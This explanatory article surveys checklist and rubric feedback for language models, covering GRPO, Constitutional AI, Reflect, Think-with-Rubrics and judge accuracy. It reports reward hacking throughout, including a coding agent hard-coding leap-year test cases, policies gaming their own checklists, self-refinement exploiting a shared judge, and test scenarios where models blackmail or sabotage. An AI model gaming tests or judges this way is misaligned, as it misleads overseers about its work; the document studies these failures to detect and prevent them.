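# Principle checklists as feedback for language models: self-evaluation, structured feedback and reward hacking

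## What is a principle checklist, and how does it differ from a single reward score?

A principle checklist splits the standards for a language model's answers into items that a judge decides one at a time, usually as met or not met. A principle is a standard for answers in general, such as "do not claim work that you did not do", and a criterion is one item on the list for a given answer. Many papers call the list a rubric, particularly when its items carry weights. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a rubric as a set of criteria that are written out in words, explicitly organised, independent of one another, and worded so that a second judge could reproduce each verdict. They also distinguish rubrics by level of detail. A holistic judgement gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each of several dimensions,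 such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric, the form most checklists take, consists only of yes-or-no questions.

A scalar reward is a single number that rates a whole answer. Developers have long trained language models on such numbers, and when they use a checklist in training, they often add up its verdicts to get one. This can lose information, as a small example shows.

A coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run programs, has to fix a function that returns the number of days in a month. The function gives 28 for every February, even in leap years. The judge checks five items.

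| Item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tests pass | met | met |
| 2. The test files are unchanged | met | met |
| 3. No inputs are special-cased | not met | met |
| 4. The report says what was not done | met | met |
| 5. The change stays within the task | met | not met |
| Share of items met | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Answer A adds a line that returns 29 for February 2020 and February 2024, the two leap years in the tests, and leaves the faulty rule unchanged. It passes item 4 because its report mentions that other years are unchanged. Answer B fixes the rule but also renames some variables in a neighbouring file, which it wasn't asked to do. Both answers score 0.8, even though A cheated and B was overeager.

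### How a reward changes a language model

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and drawing one of them. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt and receives a score for each. An update to its parameters then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. This cycle repeats over many prompts. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this differs from ordinary fine-tuning, where the model learns to predict each next token of example answers supplied to it. Reinforcement learning works on whole responses and includes negative feedback, so the policy learns what to avoid as well as what to repeat.

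No formula measures the quality of a chat answer, so developers collect human preferences. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number for a prompt and an answer. If the chosen answer scores r_c and the rejected answer r_r, the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, called the loss. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Minimising the loss therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

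The calculation uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The calculation also omits annotators' reasons for their preferences. One person may have preferred an answer for its accuracy and another for its warmth, but the reward model combines both into a single number.

The reward can be simpler in mathematics and programming. A program can compare the final answer with the known solution, or run unit tests, which call the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In Lambert's example, the reward is 1 when every test passes. Answers A and B would both get a reward of 1, but the checklist's verdicts on items 3 and 5 record faults that the tests do not detect.

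### GRPO in numbers

The method that turns scores into updates in much of the work on checklists is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of about the policy's own size to predict how well an answer should score, and compares the actual score with the prediction. GRPO drops the second network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average takes the place of the prediction:

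advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect. Two other terms limit how much a single update can change the policy and how far the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, and its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

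In a group of four answers, A and B each score 0.8, while C and D each meet two of five items and score 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so A and B each get an advantage of +1, and C and D each get −1. The update therefore makes A's tokens more likely, including the hard-coded line for February 2024, and gives them the same advantage as the tokens in B's genuine fix.

An answer's advantage depends on the other scores in its group. If C and D had met all five items, the mean would be 0.9, and A and B would both get −1. If all four had scored 0.8, every advantage would be zero and the group would provide no training signal, even if two of the answers had got their scores by cheating. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a gap of one item push the policy as hard as a gap of two. If C and D score 0.6 instead of 0.4, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is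 0.1, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts on which the answers score nearly alike. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but this has a drawback on hard prompts where only one answer in the group succeeds.

### Reward hacking, proxy scores and reference scores

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the policy gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but a higher score no longer reflects progress toward the goal. Lambert links this to Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Reinforcement learning puts a lot of pressure on the link between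 score and goal because it reinforces whatever raised the score, regardless of how.

Researchers need two scores to detect the problem. They use the proxy score in training and the reference score, which comes from a source they trust more, only for checking. When the proxy rises and the reference stays flat or falls, the policy is probably hacking. For the leap-year bug, the visible tests could supply the proxy score, and hidden tests on other years could supply the reference score.

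Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for checklists in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One model judged the criteria during training. Afterwards, a panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers against the same criteria, and the reference score used the panel's unanimous verdicts. The prompts, lists and arithmetic were the same for both scores, so any gap between them had to come from the judges. The researchers call the panel a stronger reference, not the truth. They also had strong models compare answers without any list, because a panel that correctly applies a faulty list will still reproduce the list's faults.

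Their design separates two ways a checklist score can mislead, and the leap-year example illustrates both. A careless judge might overlook the hard-coded line and pass item 3, which would give A a perfect 1.0. A would also get 1.0 from a perfect judge if the list omitted item 3. In the table above, however, the list is adequate and all ten verdicts are correct, yet A still ties with B. The tie comes from aggregation, the rule that turns separate verdicts into one reward, so better judges would not fix it.

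### Four choices that distinguish the methods

Papers often use the terms "checklist", "rubric" and "constitution" inconsistently, giving similar methods different names or different methods the same name. The methods differ mainly in who writes the list, who applies it, whether it stays fixed or changes with the prompt, and how the verdicts are used.

Developers can write the list by hand, or a language model can write it. The best-known handwritten example is a constitution, a developer's statement of the principles and values that its model should follow. Lambert reprints an instruction for generating rubrics on science questions. The model receives the question and an ideal answer, and must produce 7 to 20 self-contained items, with weights from 1 to 5 for things the answer should contain and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. In some methods the model being trained proposes its own criteria,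 which saves labour but also lets it set the standard it is assessed against.

Applying the list is a separate job, and different items may need different judges. A short program can settle items 1 and 2 of the example by running the tests and comparing the test files with the originals. Items 3 to 5 need a reader, who may be a person, a separate model, or the policy looking at its own work. Developers have an incentive to use models because they are cheaper. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more and a model's at under a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but biased. This matters for training because a policy can learn to exploit an error that a judge makes every time but can do little with one that occurs at random. Judges also differ a lot. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges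 with their panel's majority vote on medical answers, agreement per criterion ranged from 61.9% for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 92.6% for GPT-5.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, use Bayesian notation to distinguish fixed lists from lists written for each prompt. A constitution is a prior P(R), a distribution over criteria before anyone has seen the prompt, and a list written for the prompt x comes from the posterior P(R | x). They concede that many of the systems they cover perform no Bayesian updating, so the notation is best read as a way of arranging methods by how closely the criteria fit the prompt. Real lists often mix general and prompt-specific criteria. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Half its items are hard rules specific to the request (exactly five artefacts, each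 from a different culture and period), and the other half are principles that would suit almost any answer, such as avoiding irrelevant detail.

The five items in the coding example would apply to nearly any bug. An item specific to this bug could require the function to return 29 for February 2000 and 28 for February 1900, which would catch answer A without a judge having to spot the special-casing. But someone has to write such items for every prompt in the training set, and a wrong item does harm. One compromise is to start from a general list for each domain and let a model fill in the details.

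The last choice is how to use the verdicts. They can guide a revision, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model criticises and rewrites its drafts against written principles. They can be combined into a reward, usually as a weighted sum. They can go back to the model as text, such as "item 3 failed: the function returns a stored value for 2024", so that it can try again or a training method can use the explanation. Or they can form a separate report that tells a user or developer, item by item, whether the model says it complied. A plain average would treat A and B alike, while a revision would remove a hard-coded line from one and undo some renaming in the other.

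### What "internal" can mean

Writers use the terms "internal checklist" and "internalised principles" to mean different things. The list may be in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers. The model may judge its own answer. Or training may have changed the model's habits so that it follows the principles without seeing a list. Any of these can occur without the others. A model can have item 3 in its context and still special-case the inputs, and a policy can learn to satisfy a list that only an outside judge reads. Standard training on rubric rewards works this way, since the policy sees only the prompt, while the judge sees the prompt, the answer and the list.

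Mahmoud and colleagues measure how far a policy has internalized a checklist. They place the list in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each prompt, and compute the policy's per-token log-probability for those answers with and without the list. They call the difference the "self-internalization gap". A gap near zero means that the policy writes much the same way with or without the list. The measure needs no judge, so it takes little compute, but a model that ignores the list when it is present would also show a gap near zero. Chen and colleagues use "internalized" differently, for standards that an agent generates and revises for itself.

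## How does a model check and revise its own answer against principles?

A developer can use written principles without any reward, by having the model criticise and rewrite its own drafts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, built a training method at Anthropic around this cycle. They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without collecting human labels of which answers are harmful. Their only human guidance about harm was 16 principles for revising answers, 16 for comparing them, and a few worked examples.

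### Draft, critique and revision

The cycle starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which often helps with harmful requests. Some of the prompts come from red teaming, in which people try to get a model to produce harmful output, and the rest are written by a model in the same style.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft answer names an app that can do it. The researchers add an instruction to the conversation asking the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The researchers then ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hack.

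A principle here is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the rewrite. Each prompt goes through four rounds, and the researchers draw a pair at random for each, so the model never checks its answer against the whole list at once. With the leap-year bug, the model might look only for special-cased inputs in one round and only for unreported gaps in the next. Bai and colleagues read through samples and found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and that later revisions made less obvious improvements.

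They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the 182,831 red-team prompts, paired with the revised answers from all four rounds, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. The pairs leave out the critiques, so this stage teaches the model to give the corrected answer straight away but not to criticise a draft.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique step matters by asking models to revise their drafts without one. Small models produced more harmful revisions this way, but there was no noticeable difference for large models. The critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. Much of the benefit for large models seems to have come from a second attempt with an instruction to remove harm, rather than from a correct diagnosis. The researchers kept the critiques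 because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. A preference model scored the revisions, and the researchers warn that such scores become less reliable at high values. Helpfulness scores fell as the number of revisions increased.

### Where the critique ends and the score begins

The second phase of Constitutional AI is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads the prompt, both answers and one randomly drawn principle, such as an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. It then picks answer A or B. The researchers use the probabilities it assigns to A and B as the label, for example 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. They train a preference model, also called a reward model, on these labels and on human comparisons of helpfulness. They then train the fine-tuned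 model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

The label doesn't retain any written feedback. It records which answer was preferred and by how much, but not which principle applied or what was wrong with the other answer. The preference model combines labels made under 16 principles with human judgements of helpfulness, and the policy receives a single number. Answers are never scored on each principle separately, so nobody can trace a low score to a failed principle, as they could with a checklist.

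Bai and colleagues also had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, which made larger models more accurate on 438 test comparisons. But after arguing for one answer, the model gave it a probability close to 100%, and policies trained on these labels produced more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by limiting every label to between 40% and 60%. The reasoning could still change which answer was preferred, but even a flagrant violation could not produce a preference stronger than 60–40.

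Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. The new models also almost never dodged sensitive questions. However, models trained too much showed the effects of Goodhart's law. Some scolded the user, and some added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to red-team prompts.

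Anthropic addressed this by editing its list of principles. *Claude's Constitution* (2023), which sets out the principles then used for Claude models, includes several that favour answers that are not preachy or condescending. A developer can fix this kind of fault quickly, but has to notice it first.

### One broad principle or many narrow ones

It isn't obvious how many principles a model needs if it sees only one at a time. Bai and colleagues varied the number and found no significant effect on harmlessness scores, though they expected more principles to produce more varied answers. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

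"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" compares a preference model trained on the single principle "do what's best for humanity" with one trained on principles aimed at five traits, including a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The model trained on the single principle was slightly worse at picking out answers that avoided the traits. Crowdworkers found a policy trained with that preference model almost as harmless as one trained on principles about specific harms. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms.

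The trait tests mostly checked whether the model would agree with statements such as one about shaping the political and economic world to serve its own goals. They measured what a model writes about itself, which may differ from how it acts when it has tools and a task. Kundu and colleagues also warn that a one-line constitution leaves an opaque AI model to settle the value questions that people would otherwise have answered in writing.

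Anthropic reported a similar result from trial and error in 2023. One broad principle about being harmless and ethical worked very well, while much longer and more specific principles tended to generalise worse. This result is about how to word a single principle, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that a more detailed set of principles gives finer control.

### Checking every principle at once

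Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, dropped the training and gave the model the whole list. Reflect works while the model is answering a user, in these steps:

1. The model reads all the principles with the user's question and writes an answer.
2. The same model rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. If the lowest rating is below a threshold, the model gets its answer and ratings back, criticises the answer on the flagged principles, and writes a revision.
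4. If no rating is below the threshold, the first answer goes to the user unchanged.

In an example of Reflect, a user asks where to buy a gun for protection, and the model's draft explains where people can buy guns in the United States. The model rates the draft 2 for considering all perspectives, 4 for keeping to the limits of an AI assistant, 3 for clarifying missing context and 4 for conciseness. Reflect compares the lowest rating with a threshold, which the researchers set at 3, so the 2 triggers a revision. The draft would have passed if Reflect used the average rating, 3.25. The revised answer mentions that communities see gun ownership differently.

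The researchers tested three models on 500 prompts from each of two red-teaming datasets. They chose principles that developers were unlikely to have trained into the models, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. GPT-4.1 scored the final answers on each principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. For comparison, they also tested the same models with the principles in the prompt but without a second pass.

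| List | Model | Violations with principles in the prompt only | Violations with Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 12 principles | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| 12 principles | Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 principles | GPT-4.1-mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 principles | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| 10 principles | Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

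Average scores alone would have understated the improvement. On the 12-principle list, GPT-4.1-mini's violations fell by more than half, but its average score rose only from 4.55 to 4.65. The judge also seems reasonably reliable, because it agreed with human raters on 81% to 89% of violation verdicts, while the raters agreed with one another on 80% to 85%. However, GPT-4.1-mini used five times as many tokens on the 12-principle list with the second pass as without it.

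### When self-checking fails

These gains contrast with older research in which self-correction did badly. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models without outside feedback struggled to fix their own reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying. Bell and colleagues note that doubts about self-correction come overwhelmingly from research on mathematics and factual questions. They argue that with principles, a model is better at spotting a violation in a finished answer than at avoiding it while writing the answer.

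This seems plausible for many of their principles. A model can tell whether an answer contains a non-Western parallel just by reading it. But to find a wrong step in a calculation, it may need the same ability it lacked when it made the mistake. Self-checking should likewise help less with a principle such as "do not state anything false", because reading the answer doesn't show whether it is true.

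*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024) describes a different problem. A model edited essays over several rounds in response to comments and ratings from a model judge. The judge's ratings rose while human ratings stalled or fell. The writer and the judge were the same underlying model, so the edits could exploit weaknesses they shared. This happened without any parameter updates, so a model can exploit a judge within a single conversation as well as over a training run.

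Reflect makes this less likely by running only one round and leaving an answer alone if it passes. Bell and colleagues compared it with a version of Self-Refine, an older method in which a model repeatedly critiques and rewrites its own output. On the demanding 12-principle list, Self-Refine did better, cutting violations to 1.4%, but it used 28 times as many tokens as the baseline. On a list covering only honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model already followed, Self-Refine raised violations from 0.27% to 0.53%, or to 0.60% when run for a single cycle, while Reflect's rate was 0.20%. If the researchers used 500 prompts here as elsewhere, those rates come to 4, 8, 9 and 3 violations in 1,500 verdicts. That is too few to prove much, though it fits the older warning that needless revision can spoil a good answer.

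Bell and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 answers that Reflect had revised. Its average score without any principles in the prompt rose from 1.68 to 4.60, close to what the full procedure achieves. But when they ran Reflect on a fine-tuned model, quality could be lower than with an ordinary one. They suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned to make its answers look compliant, including by naming principles outright, and that its self-ratings then missed the real faults. They did not confirm this explanation, but if it is right, training a model on answers revised through a self-check can make its own self-checks less reliable.

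### Training the decision to keep or revise

Reflect relies on a model's existing skill at self-criticism. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), Bell, Zhang and colleagues train that skill. The model writes a draft, comments on it against the principles, decides whether to keep or revise it, and gives a final answer, all in one pass. The principles change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to learn how to apply a list rather than memorise one. QA-LIGN also trains a model to revise, but it uses a fixed set of principles.

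Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns the format from examples that pair its own drafts with criticism and revisions written by the larger GPT-4.1. Each example includes 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125, and two-thirds of the examples end in a revision. The second stage uses GRPO, with a judge model comparing answers in pairs. The model being trained gains reward if its revision beats its own draft. It could easily exploit that reward by writing a bad draft and then repairing it, so the judge also compares the draft with one from the untrained model and the model loses reward if its draft is worse. Smaller reward terms encourage correct formatting, penalise length beyond 512 tokens and rank the answers within each group.

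The researchers trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on principles left out of training. The judge for these tests was Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different model family than the GPT judges used in training. It preferred Reflect-Reasoning to ordinary system prompting (listing the principles in the model's standing instructions) in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. Against an untrained model prompted to follow the Reflect steps, the figure was 66.8% to 86.9%. In the validation comparisons, the majority of human annotators favoured Reflect-Reasoning 85.3% of the time, and the judge favoured it 91.3% of the time. Reflect-Reasoning also led to fewer serious violations than system prompting for all five models, and fewer than prompted Reflect for four of them.

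Part of the advantage came from revising more often. The trained models revised over 90% of their drafts, while the prompted ones revised between 21% and 99%. To separate the quality of revisions from their frequency, Bell and colleagues looked only at cases where both models revised. Tulu 8B still won 82.9% of these, but Olmo 32B's win rate fell from 84.5% overall to 58.6%. With only 70 cases, the Olmo result is compatible with no advantage. Most of that model's measured gain may have come from learning to revise more often.

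Final answers were also about twice as long as those from prompted Reflect, so the judge may have favored them for their length. However, the win rates stayed much the same when the researchers compared only answers that were no longer than their rivals.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the strong training judge with the original, untrained Tulu model. The resulting policy beat prompted Reflect 79.7% of the time, compared with 86.9% when trained with the strong judge and 64.4% after the first stage alone. So a model's own judgement can provide a useful training signal here, although GPT-4.1 had already provided examples of good critiques. Bell and colleagues say they cannot rule out reward hacking in which the final answer does not follow from the written reasoning, so a good critique does not prove that the model used it.

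### Writing the checklist before the answer

All of these methods check an answer after the model has drafted it. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a checklist first and then answer with that list in context. In one example, a user asks for advice in capital letters and no more than 30 words. The model that began with a checklist met both requirements. A model that reasoned freely noticed both and checked its answer, but wrongly concluded that it had met them.

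The reward has three terms:

R = 0.3 × R_gold + 0.5 × R_self + 0.2 × R_format

R_gold is the share of items on a reference checklist that the answer meets. This checklist comes from the training dataset and is hidden from the policy. R_self is the share of items on the policy's own checklist that the answer meets. For both scores, a separately trained judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and hard requirements count twice as much as general principles. R_format is 1 if the output has the right structure and the policy's checklist has exactly ten items. The score falls steadily to 0 as the number of items drops to five or rises to fifteen.

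The policy could write trivial criteria, such as "the answer uses words", and then meet them all. Yu and colleagues intend R_format to prevent this, but it only counts the items. Suppose an answer meets 70% of the reference list and 70% of a demanding ten-item list of its own. Its reward is 0.21 + 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.76. If the policy swaps its own list for ten trivial items, the same answer gets 0.21 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.91. The swap would lower the reward only if it worsened the answer enough to push R_gold below 0.2. The main protection is that a useful list helps the policy write a better answer, which raises R_gold.

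On three benchmarks of instruction following, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 57.9, compared with 54.0 for a model that reasoned freely and trained only on the reference lists. The benchmarks don't use the model's own lists, so the model could not have raised these scores directly by writing easy criteria. Surprisingly, training without R_gold still gave 57.2, slightly above the 56.8 from the same design without R_self.

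Yu and colleagues tested the lists themselves by giving them to another model as a guide for judging answers on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Lists from the original, untrained model led to 71.3% accuracy. Training with R_gold raised this to 74.6%, and the mixed reward gave 73.6%, but training without R_gold lowered it to 68.1%. The researchers conclude that training on R_self alone turns the lists into cues that suit the model's own writing, not good general standards. A drift towards easier items would produce the same drop, so these figures don't show which explanation is correct.

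They also credit R_self with making answers more consistent with the model's own lists. The mixed reward raised consistency by an average of 14.1 points across two benchmarks, but R_gold alone raised it by 12.4 points by the same measure, so R_self added little.

### From a list of principles to an explanation

In January 2026, while researchers were finding new ways to apply lists, Anthropic replaced its 2023 principles with a long explanatory document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Anthropic described the earlier version as a list of standalone principles. Nolan (2026) gives choosing the least racist or sexist response as an example of the older kind of instruction. Anthropic said that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways if they are to use good judgement in new situations.

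The Decoder reports that Anthropic now uses fixed rules only for "hard constraints". Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, gives the ban on helping with bioweapons as an example. Azar also says that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate training data and rank responses, so a written explanation can still end up as a preference between two answers.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe experiments at Anthropic on whether reasons help. They study agentic misalignment, using fictional scenarios in which a model acting on its own may blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22% of tests. The researchers fine-tuned it on several datasets.

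| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model also discusses its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first two datasets show the same good conduct in the same kind of situation, so the gap between 15% and 3% is fairly direct evidence that explanations matter. The explanations are in the model's visible answers, because the researchers had turned off its private reasoning.

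In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and Claude talks the decision through with them. Although these conversations look little like the tests, training on 3 million tokens of them did as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resemble the tests. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older, broader alignment assessment, so the improvement extended beyond the three kinds of scenario.

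The researchers also used a self-check to make the advice data. Claude drafts a response, then reads the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit that section better. When the model was trained on responses without this rewrite, its rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. The rewrite closely resembles the revision stage of Constitutional AI, but uses a section of explanatory text instead of a one-line principle.

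The experiments compare good behaviour alone with good behaviour plus an explanation, so they don't settle whether explanations work better than lists of principles. To get the explanations in the 3% dataset, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote, then removed them before training. The best set of instructions told the model to be transparent, reject deception, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans, which resembles a short list of principles. A direct test would compare two datasets made with the same prompts and rewriting step, one using only the principles and the other using the explanatory text.

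Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which teach the content without example conversations to imitate. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had absorbed more than the wording. But the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

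None of these tests involved a reward that the model could exploit. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training environments that encourage it. A model can learn to explain why blackmail is wrong and still special-case the tests in a coding task if doing so is rewarded.

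## Is judging item by item more accurate than one overall verdict?

A judge asked to rate answer A to the leap-year bug overall may give too much weight to the passing tests and the tidy report. If it is asked only whether the code special-cases any inputs, it has to look for the line about February 2020 and 2024, and the tidiness of the report matters less. Narrower questions should therefore make verdicts more accurate, even before any model trains against the judge. Such training can make the judge's errors grow.

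Overall verdicts also have known weaknesses. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents software for writing and scoring checklists, notes that judges comparing two answers can favour one because of its position, and that ratings on a scale are subjective. A judge's scores can also conflict with its own choices between answers. In *TrustJudge*, this happened in 23.3% of cases with Llama-3.1-70B, and a different way of computing the scores and choices lowered the rate to 14.9%.

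CheckEval, a method from 2024, scores summaries with yes-or-no questions instead of ratings. People break down a quality such as fluency into questions, and the score is the share answered yes. CheckEval reported that different judge models agreed with one another more this way. Scores therefore depend less on the choice of judge, but this doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because judges can give the same answer to a bad question.

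Judging item by item can also be less accurate. It misses any quality that isn't on the list, a badly chosen item can fail good answers, and small errors on separate items add up. Judges may also be weakest on the items that matter most. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, 2026) tested judges on requests with several requirements. Judges that did well overall were not always reliable at spotting requirements that an answer had missed or only partly met, which were rarer than the ones it had met.

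### When checklists helped

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts made with and without checklists. It tested eight judge models, ranging from 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o, with checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six different ways. The judges picked the better answer in each of 885 pairs in one task and rated 250 answers from 1 to 5 in the other, and the researchers compared the results with human verdicts.

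One study used checklists selectively, on the suspicion that they help most when the judge is unsure. Each judge first gave ten verdicts without a checklist, and used one only if those verdicts varied by more than a set amount. In pairwise comparisons, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. It made no statistically significant difference in the ratings.

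Checklists as a whole also did better on the pairs, where judging without one was the worst option for six of the eight models. On the ratings, however, the most basic type of checklist was the worst option for half of the models, worse than using no checklist. No single way of writing the checklist was best for every model and task.

The ratings were a weaker test because the human experts didn't agree much with one another. The correlation between their ratings was 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, while the people who labelled the pairs agreed over 90% of the time. Many checklist items that didn't help predict the human ratings still matched criteria that people had written. Furuhashi and colleagues think this may be because the human ratings were inconsistent, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that the items were wrong.

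### What the items ask for

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated the content of a checklist from its format. In their main experiment, an agent inspects a fictional company's cloud account and reports its security problems. The researchers built 12 accounts with two planted problems each, so they knew which reports were right. They used 24 correct reports and 48 with one flaw, such as a missed problem or an invented one. A report passed only if it met every check.

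They wrote six checks for each account by hand and had Claude Opus 5.5 write twelve more. They then gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, each set in three formats. The table shows the share of correct reports that passed.

| Checks | Yes-or-no list | One paragraph, one verdict | Each check scored 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six handwritten | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve generated | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

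The handwritten and generated lists both caught every flawed report in all three formats. Changing the judge also made little difference. With three Claude models of different sizes as judges, the handwritten list passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports and the generated list passed 0% to 4.2%. The generated list was strict because it required things that weren't part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

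The researchers also asked for an overall verdict without any checks. All three judges passed every correct report, but Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a planted problem, while Haiku passed 83.3% of them and Opus 75.0%. The instructions hadn't told the judges to check whether a report was complete.

When the judge read the six handwritten checks together as a paragraph and gave a single verdict, it did just as well as with the list. The improvement over the bare verdict therefore came from telling the judge what to look for, and splitting the standard into items added nothing. Whoever wrote the checks also knew which problems the researchers had planted, an advantage that developers writing a list for real tasks won't have.

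Adding more good checks can help. The judge caught 52.1% of flawed reports with two of the handwritten checks, 74.0% with four, and 100% with six. It passed 95.8% of correct reports in each case.

A poor list can score well if most of the test answers are bad. Another generated list passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set where nine out of ten reports are flawed, but 52% on a balanced set, about the same as guessing. Developers often build test sets by planting faults, so it is safer to report the rates for correct and flawed reports separately.

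### How small errors add up

If an answer must pass every check, each check is another chance to fail a good answer by mistake. For example, if ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and these errors are independent, only about 60% of good answers (0.95^10) will pass all ten.

Asgari and colleagues saw this effect on two human-labelled datasets. In RAGTruth, models answer questions or summarise news using supplied texts, and annotators mark claims that the texts don't support. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the originals. Opus wrote ten general checks for each dataset, and Sonnet applied the first three, the first six or all ten.

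| Method | RAGTruth: good answers passed | RAGTruth: bad answers caught | SummEdits: good summaries passed | SummEdits: bad summaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

The average of the two rates gives the accuracy on a balanced set. On RAGTruth, accuracy was 84% for the overall verdict, 85% for three checks and 68% for ten. On SummEdits, it was 84% for the overall verdict and 80% for ten checks. On these datasets, judging item by item was at best about as accurate as giving one overall verdict, and using a long list of checks could be much less accurate.

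A few checks caused much of the damage on RAGTruth. One, which ruled out any conclusion the source didn't directly support, failed more than half of the good answers to questions. Answering from several passages usually takes some light inference, which the human annotators had accepted. When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of good answers instead of 41.2%. Format did matter here, because a judge that weighs everything together can pass an answer despite one borderline inference.

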